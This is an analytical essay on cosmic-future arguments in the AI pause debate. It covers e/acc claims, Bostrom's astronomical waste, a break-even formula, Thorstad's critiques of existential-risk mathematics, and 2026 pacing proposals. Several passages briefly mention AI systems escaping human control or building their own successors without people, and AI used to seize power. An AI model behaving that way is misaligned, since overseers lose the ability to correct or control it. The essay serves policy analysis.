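# Appeals to the cosmic future for and against pausing AI

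## What the two sides say about the cosmic future

People appeal to the cosmic future when they judge a decision made now by its effect on the life that might one day spread beyond Earth. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), some do so to argue for building the technology faster and others to argue for pausing it. A pause is a deliberate slowdown or halt in developing the most capable AI systems, by one country or by agreement among several. Pause advocates argue for a pause, whatever their reasons, while accelerationists want development to go at least as fast as it does now.

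In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist writing as Beff Jezos, and a pseudonymous collaborator, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early text of a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They wrote that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens explained why he had decided to give money to groups campaigning for a pause. A commenter on the essay complained that accelerationists "seem to not get to this part" of *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and quoted a passage in which Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

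Verdon, bayeslord and the commenter all envision a vast civilization among the stars. Verdon and bayeslord, both accelerationists, conclude that nobody should hold AI back, while the commenter concludes that safety should come before speed. The accelerationists base their vision of the future on physics, and the commenter relies on arithmetic.

### The e/acc argument from physics

Verdon and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. On their reading, matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and to preserve and copy its own form. They conclude that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns more of it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case, since things that copy themselves well consume more energy, and intelligence as a faster version of the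 same process. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. They extend the idea to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms", and describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources toward the most useful meta-organisms.

These opponents of a pause base their policy on the value of variety. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. They argue that regulators reduce variance and rely on crude models of a system too chaotic to control, so it is better to let markets discover what a new technology is good for. But Fisher's theorem is about inheritance in a breeding population. Applying it to AI policy is an analogy, and it gives no guidance on a technology that might wipe out the population.

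Verdon and bayeslord appeal to the cosmic future because most free energy lies outside the solar system, and they think a civilization that wants to last should go and get it. They consider biological bodies unsuited to this, so consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth sits at the center of everything. To the worry that humanity's successors might be intelligent without being conscious, they reply that such "zombies" would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, although much of their case depends on it, because a galaxy full of unconscious machines would not be what they say they want.

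In the notes, Verdon and bayeslord do not estimate how many lives are at stake or how likely any outcome is. Their argument rests on a direction they find in nature and on the belief that people ought to help it along. Readers have attacked that belief. One commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that is not a reason to let her die.

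The appeal to thermodynamics also gives little reason for urgency. If thermodynamics favors expanding intelligence as strongly as the notes suggest, a pause of a few years will hardly prevent it. Verdon and bayeslord give a separate reason, that a civilization trying to stay as it is invites "catastrophic failure", but this claim about risk needs the same kind of evidence as a pause advocate's claim that AI is dangerous.

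### Expected value, and whose lives go into it

Bostrom's reasoning depends on expected value and existential risk, two concepts that recur throughout the debate. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. People could survive such an event and still lose nearly everything they might have achieved.

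Suppose 100 people live on an island and can adopt a new technology today. It has a 99% chance of giving each of them ten more years of life and a 1% chance of killing everyone, in which case each would lose forty years. The expected gain to the islanders is 0.99 × 1,000 minus 0.01 × 4,000, or 950 years of life. If they leave the technology to their grandchildren, the danger will be gone, but today's islanders will gain nothing. Suppose also that, unless the islanders die out, a million more people will be born there over the coming centuries and live for seventy years each. Extinction would prevent those 70 million years of life, so a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 700,000 years.

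People who agree on every fact and probability in the story can still disagree about what the islanders should do. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how existing people fare, so the islanders should count the 950 years and go ahead. On the impersonal view, creating additional good lives is a benefit in itself, so the 700,000 far outweighs the 950 and they should wait.

Some versions of the person-affecting view also count future people who will exist whatever anyone decides. This adds few people because, as Bostrom points out, almost any decision big enough to shape the future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, and so who is born. In practice, these versions are mostly concerned with people alive now.

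### Bostrom's estimate of astronomical waste

Bostrom used the term "astronomical waste" for the value lost with each unit of time that people delay settling space and using its resources. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so a civilization that fills a region of space a second later than it could have loses a second of living at full capacity.

To put a number on this, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about ten trillion (10¹³) stars, and that an average star could sustain about ten billion (10¹⁰) people. That makes 10²³ people alive at once. If a life lasts about a century, or roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, each second of delay forgoes around 30 trillion (3 × 10¹³) lives. Bostrom's phrase is "over ten trillion".

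This was his cautious figure, and it assumes flesh-and-blood people. His larger one assumes that minds can run on computers:

- A star, with a planet-sized computer built around it, could power about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.
- Spread over a century, that is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives for every second of delay, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

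He set aside a still larger estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumed a civilization could use all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

These lives are "lost" only in the sense that they never begin, so the calculation will matter to someone who holds the impersonal view but not to a strict person-affecting theorist. It also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up from person to person, and that a good life counts for as much in a billion years as it does today. Bostrom thought the result would hold even if the last two assumptions were relaxed somewhat.

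The inputs are uncertain. Ten billion people per star is a supposition, and the computer figure assumes that simulated minds would have experiences like ours. Bostrom answered that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge. This is fair as a point about arithmetic, since the cautious estimate divided by a million is still ten million lives a second. But the arithmetic cannot test whether settlement will happen at all, or whether the total is the right thing to care about.

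Bostrom acknowledged that his figures seemed to favor hurrying, but he rejected that conclusion, arguing that even a small change in existential risk outweighs any delay people could realistically cause. The commenter on Dickens's essay therefore read the paper correctly. Anyone who cites Bostrom's lives per second in favor of speed is using his premise to support a conclusion he rejected.

Writers have since come to use "astronomical waste" more loosely. According to the wiki on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), they often mean the cost of never settling space, or of settling it badly. The wiki's editors suggest calling that idea "astronomical stakes" instead. In the AI debate, people usually use the phrase to make a stronger claim, that the long-term future is so valuable that effects on it outweigh effects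 on people alive today. A person can accept that the waste is enormous and still deny that it settles any policy question.

### Who makes the appeal today

The most prominent recent example comes from Elon Musk. When his rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026, he described their joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Fortune (2026) reported the statement, and IBTimes UK's *xAI Merger With SpaceX Reveals Terrifying Goal of 'Sentient Sun' AI Satellites* (2026) traced it to SpaceX's website. Verdon and bayeslord also write of the "light of consciousness" in the e/acc notes. Musk made a practical case as well, estimating that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to generate computing power for AI.

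That statement is not an argument against a pause, and a speaker's use of cosmic language is a poor guide to the policy he will support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, and that both Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI responded favorably.

Many accelerationists make their case without appealing to the cosmic future. Matthew Barnett, who defends faster AI development on the EA Forum, bases his case on medicine, prosperity and a greater variety of products for the billions of people now living. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says that opponents keep asking him why he ignores the next billion years, and that the question almost never comes up outside debates about AI. He replies that nobody can predict effects over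 such a span, and that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years. He accepts that a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by enough, but he doubts that it would, partly because he thinks technologies become safe through wide use and repair.

On the pause side, Dickens makes a modest appeal to the future. He writes that the case for hurrying makes sense only if one thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely (he suggests under 0.1%) or places minimal value on future generations. Earlier AI benefits people alive now, whereas extinction harms everyone who would have come after. He adds that his argument requires only giving significant weight to people not yet born. It does not require being a "strong longtermist", someone who thinks the far future should dominate our choices, or estimating the number of stars.

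He also has a simpler motive. He believes that AI out of human control is his most likely cause of death, and he says "I'd rather not die". In a reply to a reader, he gave an off-the-cuff estimate of 30% for the chance that AI causes human extinction. With a risk that high, the deaths of people alive today are already a large part of the case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pause advocates, base their case mainly on the deaths of people alive today. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "everyone" includes the reader. Refuting Bostrom's arithmetic would not refute their argument, just as refuting the thermodynamics of e/acc would not refute Barnett's.

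### The kinds of pause now under discussion

An argument that justifies a three-month wait between AI models may not come close to justifying a worldwide halt with no end date. People have proposed both, along with several things in between. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. Dickens favors government regulation to pause or slow development, and treaties to restrain arms races. He also sketched a procedure for companies that say they must build the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. He wrote that if they mean it, they should stop, learn everything they can from the current model, and publish a report on how a stronger one would help. They should resume only if outside reviewers strongly agree that the report is reasonable.

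Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people. They said that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to use the option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Some accounts treated the essay as a call for a slowdown, which goes further than what Favaro and Clark wrote.

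Favaro and Clark's conditions for a pause are demanding. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that continued in secret could take the lead. Somebody would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. A single company could stop immediately on its own, but Favaro and Clark thought this would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who is in front. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might also forbid competitors from making such an agreement.

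In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. They said they feared that AI's capabilities would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. One signatory's comment lists understanding the cosmos alongside curing diseases as things AI could help people do. By early September, Anthropic had gone further, writing in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

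Amodei's own proposal followed that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on speed limits with their governments, and those countries then to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. His reasons all concern the near term. He weighs the value of medical progress, citing his own early cancer and his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later, against the risks of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems.

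By November Amodei was distinguishing more sharply between pausing AI and slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but also asked for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If "pause" is defined broadly enough to include slowdowns, he is proposing one, though he rejects the name. He uses cosmic imagery only once in the essay, when he objects to people who picture building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how developers and governments behave.

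AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, describes the most specific version so far, from the start of December. Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that governments be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said the same day that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning the rules would end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

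## Put both appeals into one calculation

Among people who cite the cosmic future, accelerationists usually count what people would lose by reaching the stars late, while pause advocates count what people would lose by never reaching them. Both losses amount to fewer expected years of a flourishing civilization, so we can compare them in one calculation to find how long a delay would be worthwhile for a given reduction in risk.

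### The break-even formula

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the chance of a good future if nobody pauses.
- Δp ("delta p") is the change that a pause makes to that chance.
- T is the number of years that a good future would last.
- t is the number of years by which the pause delays it.

Suppose that every year of the good future has the same value, v. Without a pause, the expected value of the future is p × T × v. With one, the chance becomes p + Δp and the good future loses t years. On the impersonal view, a pause is the better choice if

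(p + Δp) × (T − t) × v > p × T × v

Since v appears on both sides, it cancels. Rearranging the rest gives

Δp / (p + Δp) > t / T

The left side is the share of the improved chance that comes from the pause, and the right side is the share of the future that people give up by waiting. If a pause raised the chance of a good future from 50% to 60%, the left side would be one-sixth. The pause would be worthwhile if it used up less than one-sixth of the future.

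The number of people the galaxies could hold doesn't affect the break-even point, because v cancels. A larger population raises the loss from delay and the loss from extinction by the same factor. Bostrom's figure for minds running on computers is about a million billion times his figure for biological people, yet both give the same break-even point, so quoting more lives per second helps neither side. The number matters only when someone compares the far future with something outside it, such as benefits to people alive today.

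The delay t may differ from the length of the pause. If one country pauses while others continue, t and Δp may both be close to zero. A ten-year worldwide pause might delay the good future by ten years, or by less if other research continued and developers caught up quickly afterward.

### Bostrom's ten million years

Bostrom put reducing risk ahead of speed because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

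He did not show his working, but the formula reproduces the result. Let p be 0.90, Δp be 0.01 and T be a billion years. The left side is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%, and 1.1% of a billion years is about 11 million years. A lower p justifies a longer delay, because a delay loses something only if the good future happens. If p were 0.50, the same gain of one percentage point would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years.

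The philosopher Toby Ord derived a similar rule in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of civilization at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left, while reducing a near-term existential risk multiplies the whole area. If civilization spends most of its life on a high plateau, advancing progress is better only if the advance, as a percentage of humanity's lifespan, exceeds the percentage increase in the chance of survival. (Going from 80% to 81% is an increase of 1.25%.) If humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

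Bostrom slightly overstated the point when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing, because the effect on probability has to pass a threshold. If T is a billion years and p is 0.90, a one-year delay has to raise the probability by about one in a billion to be worthwhile. That threshold is low enough for his purposes, but it rises as T shrinks.

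### Why a harmful pause would be just as costly

The cosmic argument therefore favors a pause much more than it opposes one. An accelerationist who accepts a billion-year future, and who objects to a pause only because starlight would be wasted, has to maintain that pausing for a year would improve humanity's odds by less than one in a billion, which few people could claim to know.

But Δp can also be negative. Suppose a pause lowered the chance of a good future from 90% to 89%, perhaps because less careful developers took the lead. The loss would equal that from a delay of about 11 million years that left the chance unchanged. Anyone who believed this would have as strong a cosmic reason to oppose the pause as Bostrom's readers have to support a pause that works.

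Bostrom wrote that a utilitarian of his kind should choose safety "if the goal of speed conflicts with the goal of global safety". He did not argue that they always conflict, so an accelerationist can accept all his numbers and reply that speed is safer. Verdon and bayeslord do this when they warn that a civilization invites catastrophe by trying to stay as it is, and so does Barnett when he argues that technologies become safe through wide use and repair. These are claims about Δp, and the number of stars is not evidence for or against them.

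### If civilization keeps growing, or ends by its own hand

The formula treats every year of the future as equally valuable, but a civilization spreading through space would grow, and a delay removes years from the end, when the civilization would be largest. Ord mentions cubic growth as one possible pattern, since a civilization expanding in all directions fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. The final year would then be worth four times the average year, and Bostrom's percentage point of risk reduction would justify about 2.8 million years of delay instead of 11 million, so reducing risk would still matter far more than speed.

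The formula also assumes that a civilization that starts late gets fewer years. This is true if something outside human control, such as the death of the stars, fixes the end date. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers an end date that depends on progress itself. If an invention will destroy humanity soon after someone discovers it, speeding up all progress by a year brings the invention forward by a year, so people get the same future minus one year at today's quality of life. Slowing all progress by a year would add a year.

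Ord calculates that if humanity's final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that its end date is fixed is enough for faster progress to break even, and he does not conclude that progress is bad. He is also discussing progress in everything at once, whereas a pause on AI would hold back one technology while others advanced, which would change the order in which dangers and defenses arrive. In the break-even formula, t/T can overstate the loss from waiting, because a delay loses very little if a civilization's lifespan runs from whenever it starts.

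### How long a good future would last

Unlike v, T does not cancel, and the case for waiting millions of years depends on T being enormous. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that prominent writers greatly overestimate the value of preventing a catastrophe. He thinks they confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one period, ignore other dangers, and assume that far too many people will live in the future.

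Thorstad illustrates the confusion about time with a calculation from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom reasoned that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would therefore be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that the risk being reduced has to be cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in the billion years.

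If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many of the writers Thorstad criticizes put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. People can do something about the dangers of their own century but have little influence over dangers a million years from now.

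Bostrom's single percentage point has the same ambiguity. A pause might reduce the risk from developing advanced AI by one percentage point, but humanity would still face later dangers. A more careful use of the formula defines p as the chance of surviving the development of advanced AI, and T as the expected length of the future after that, accounting for all the later dangers.

Those later dangers are part of what Thorstad calls background risk, the existential risk from all sources other than the one a policy addresses. If it stays at r per century forever, civilization lasts for 1/r centuries on average. At 1% a century, T is about 10,000 years, and cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 110 years. At 20% a century, T is about 500 years, and the same cut justifies about five and a half years. Delay does harm in this case because the other dangers continue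 during the wait. It does less harm if the pause also slows some of the technologies behind them.

Thorstad applied the correction to a study of biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their models, the spending saves a year of life for between $18 and $50. Thorstad puts the cost at $7,100 to $20,000 if total existential risk is 20% a century. If the spending reduces risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

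In the simplest model in another 2023 paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less in a more dangerous world, because another disaster will probably come soon. This is odd, since people often argue that preventing catastrophe is important by saying that humanity is in great danger.

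The case for a pause depends on which danger is high. It is strong if AI is very dangerous and a pause would make it much safer, because Δp is then large. But if civilization is fragile in general and always will be, T is short and the cosmic part of the case is weak. A pause advocate who believes both cannot assume a billion-year future.

### Whether population matters

Thorstad's remaining objection is that writers estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, and then assume that it will be full. Birth rates have fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many rich countries have been below the replacement level for decades. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. The philosopher William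 MacAskill illustrates a long future on Earth with five million groups of ten billion people each, whereas this projection implies only two or three such groups.

Space settlement does not automatically restore the larger numbers. Thorstad examines a model by Christian Tarsney in which people expand from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney finds that spending a million dollars on preventing extinction is better than spending it on health care now if the later risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changes one assumption, so that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new world before moving on to the next, about five light-years away. The later risk then has to be below about 0.15% a century.

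These corrections matter a great deal to a donor choosing between preventing extinction and buying mosquito nets, but less to the choice between pausing and not pausing. The number of people alive in a given year is part of v, which cancels out of that comparison. Halving the population of every future century would halve both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

Population does matter if it dwindles toward zero, because the future is then short in practice. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, thirty billion births would take about 230 years, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only about two and a half years of delay. But projections based on human birth rates may be a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. Thorstad himself points out that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available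 space.

### The time of perils

People who think humanity is in great danger can still defend a long T if they expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations that gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it. Some perish, while others limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils". Philosophers now use the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that existential risk will be high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, fall to a very low level and stay there.

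The value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the perils last and how safe the world becomes afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad supposes that risk is 20% a century during the perils and that someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the perils last two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life at its present value. If risk falls only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils last fifty centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century however safe the world later becomes, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. One is in danger only for a weekend and should do everything possible to survive it. The other is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

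Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the danger to fall and finds none of them convincing. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad asks how greater wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of thousands, and takes greater unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, it would be looking after twenty times as many people, which would give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe.

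Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model links danger to consumption, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Research into safety can itself be dangerous, since a device that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one toward it. He also doubts that countries would spend enough on a benefit they have to share with the whole world.

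Others hope to protect humanity by settling space. Settlements on other planets would guard against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that the existential risk from natural causes this century is only about one in ten thousand, compared with a total risk of one in six. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach a colony on Mars. The distances between stars would offer better protection, but people will not settle many star systems for thousands of years.

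In a footnote, Thorstad notes that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most to a debate about AI, but he leaves it out because he considers the question too difficult to address in a single paper. That is reasonable, but it leaves his case against the hypothesis incomplete for AI policy. If AI is as powerful as both sides expect, it is strange to assume that background risk would stay constant after AI arrives, when it might fall a long way or rise.

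### Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), argued that the time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. An expected value is an average over every model of the future that a person takes seriously, and an unlikely model can contribute nearly all of the total. He wrote that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough, unless an equally large possibility on the other side cancels it. He thought Thorstad was wrong to treat "probably false" as a reason to set the hypothesis aside.

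The break-even formula supports him on the arithmetic. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance to background risk staying at 20% a century, which makes T about 500 years, and a 1% chance to a billion years of safety. The average T is then just over ten million years. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point now justifies about 110,000 years of delay instead of five and a half. This is a hundredth of the delay justified in Bostrom's case, but far longer than any pause anyone has proposed.

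The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arrived at the same factor of a hundred by assuming a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first.

Uncertainty about more ordinary rates has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, considers two estimates of the annual risk of extinction, 0.1% and 0.01%, which give values for T of 1,000 and 10,000 years. Someone who finds the estimates equally credible should expect T to be 5,500 years, far more than the roughly 1,800 years you get by averaging the two rates first.

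Thorstad responded in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He called Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objected that it replaces evidence with a convenient number. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that produces enormous values combines four claims: risk is now 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years without exception. Thorstad sees no reason to start by giving this combination a probability of 1%. He invents a rival "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can invent endless stories like this, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true.

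Chappell answered in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove any particular probability. He added that people start with different views of what is plausible, and that Thorstad could not simply assume his own were correct. Another commenter, David Mathers, explained why the carols are a poor comparison. Hardly anyone wants an eternity of carols, but people generally want to stay alive and may keep working to reduce the risk of disaster for as long as they exist.

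Mathers's point is a good reason to reject the most extreme probabilities, but it falls well short of establishing 1%. A much lower probability can still change a decision. For example, a worldwide pause that delays the good future by twenty years and removes one percentage point of risk breaks even if T is about 1,800 years. Someone who otherwise expects 500 years would reach that T by adding a chance of about 1.3 in a million of a billion safe years. At one in 100,000, which Thorstad mentions as possibly still too high, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of about 115 years. At 10⁻¹⁵, which he also mentions, the chance of a billion safe years adds about half a minute to T.

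Some of the replies prove less than they seem to. In the discussion below Chappell's post, Toby Crisford objected that anyone who believes in lasting safety must give a tiny probability to extinction in each later century, which also looks overconfident. He withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk does not need to fall so fast. He calculated that if the risk in century N is 1/N, the expected value of the future is infinite. But the sum grows so slowly that over a billion years it comes to only about 17 centuries, so T would be about 1,700 years. To get a vast total this way, the value of a century has to keep growing, or the risk has to fall faster than Crisford supposed.

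A more serious problem is that averaging T by itself assumes a pause helps equally in every future. Thorstad made a related criticism of the study of biological threats, arguing that the danger and the number of lives at stake belong in one model because riskier futures contain fewer people. Similarly, a world that stays safe for a billion years may be one whose people would have handled AI well without a pause. If a pause gained only a tenth of a percentage point in that world, the acceptable delay would drop from 110,000 years to about 11,000.

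The conclusion would reverse if the pause did harm in the safe world. Suppose it lowered the chance of success there by a tenth of a percentage point and raised it by one point in the dangerous world. Although the dangerous world is 99% likely, the gain there is worth about five expected years, while the loss in the safe world is worth about 10,000. Chappell's argument relies on an unlikely future to keep the stakes high, so whether to pause depends on the effect a pause would have in that future.

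### What pauses of different lengths would have to achieve

The disagreement about T matters much more for some proposals than for others. The table gives the smallest improvement, in percentage points, in the chance of a good future that would justify each delay on the impersonal view, if that chance starts at 90%. Ninety days is the longest wait between models that Amodei proposed, and two years is the upper end of the extra time he said could make a large difference.

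| Delay | T = 1 billion years | T = 10,000 years (1% risk a century) | T = 500 years (20% risk a century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.00000002 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 2 years | 0.0000002 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 20 years | 0.000002 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

A pause cannot remove more risk than AI poses. Someone who shares Dickens's rough estimate of a 30% chance that AI causes extinction could easily believe that a well-used two-year pause would remove half a percentage point, which is enough to justify the pause even with the shortest T in the table. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% could not justify it with the same T. Even eliminating that danger completely would justify a delay of only about six months if T is 500 years, though it would justify ten years if T is 10,000 and a million years if T is a billion.

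## Ask whether a pause raises or lowers the chance of a good future

On a billion-year horizon, a pause is justified if it improves humanity's odds by almost any amount, but not if it worsens them. Anyone who argues from the cosmic future therefore has to predict what developers, governments and rivals would do during and after a pause. Nobody has tried a pause, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of forecasts, written scenarios, simple models, a few incidents, and statements by companies and officials.

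*AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and three colleagues published in July 2026, is the most detailed recent case for slowing down. It recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China under which each could check that the other was complying. In its scenario, superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Some of the sharpest criticism of the plan comes from people who also want a slowdown.

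### Time for research, institutions and verification

A pause could lower the risk by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in safety techniques, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back is useful mainly because it gives people time to improve the other two.

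They disagree about how much time that takes. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that safety work could get ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with action by the US government, and two to nine months if a leading company used up its own lead. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of Larsen's co-authors, replied that making the risk very small will take many years, which probably requires an international deal.

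The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In his model, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then slow down as they run out of tractable problems. He therefore favors moving quickly toward that point and being ready to pause there. Bostrom assumes these rates, but one of Larsen's co-authors makes a similar point in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, arguing that if researchers had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they would have had to throw out most of their findings.

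Lifland nevertheless wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiations and show China that the United States is serious. The time between an early and a late pause may also be short. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he expected the critical stage to arrive by 2030, though probably not before the end of 2027.

More time would also help institutions. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their training methods and to train new models in data centers where inspectors from several countries can watch. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous flaws, and courts and legislatures could see whether a company or a president was using AI to seize power. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so helping to prevent one is a second way for a pause to raise the chance of a good future.

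Openness would let anyone running a secret project copy the published methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* includes a rough estimate that full transparency would make 38% of progress in AI capabilities available to such projects, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. But full transparency would also give the public 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions, compared with none under the strictest secrecy.

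### Whether less careful developers would take the lead

A pause could make things worse if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. Bostrom warns that work might go underground or move to less cooperative states, and that a national security exemption would push it into the military, with less public oversight. Kokotajlo estimated the American lead over China at about six months, so a halt by American companies alone would quickly use it up.

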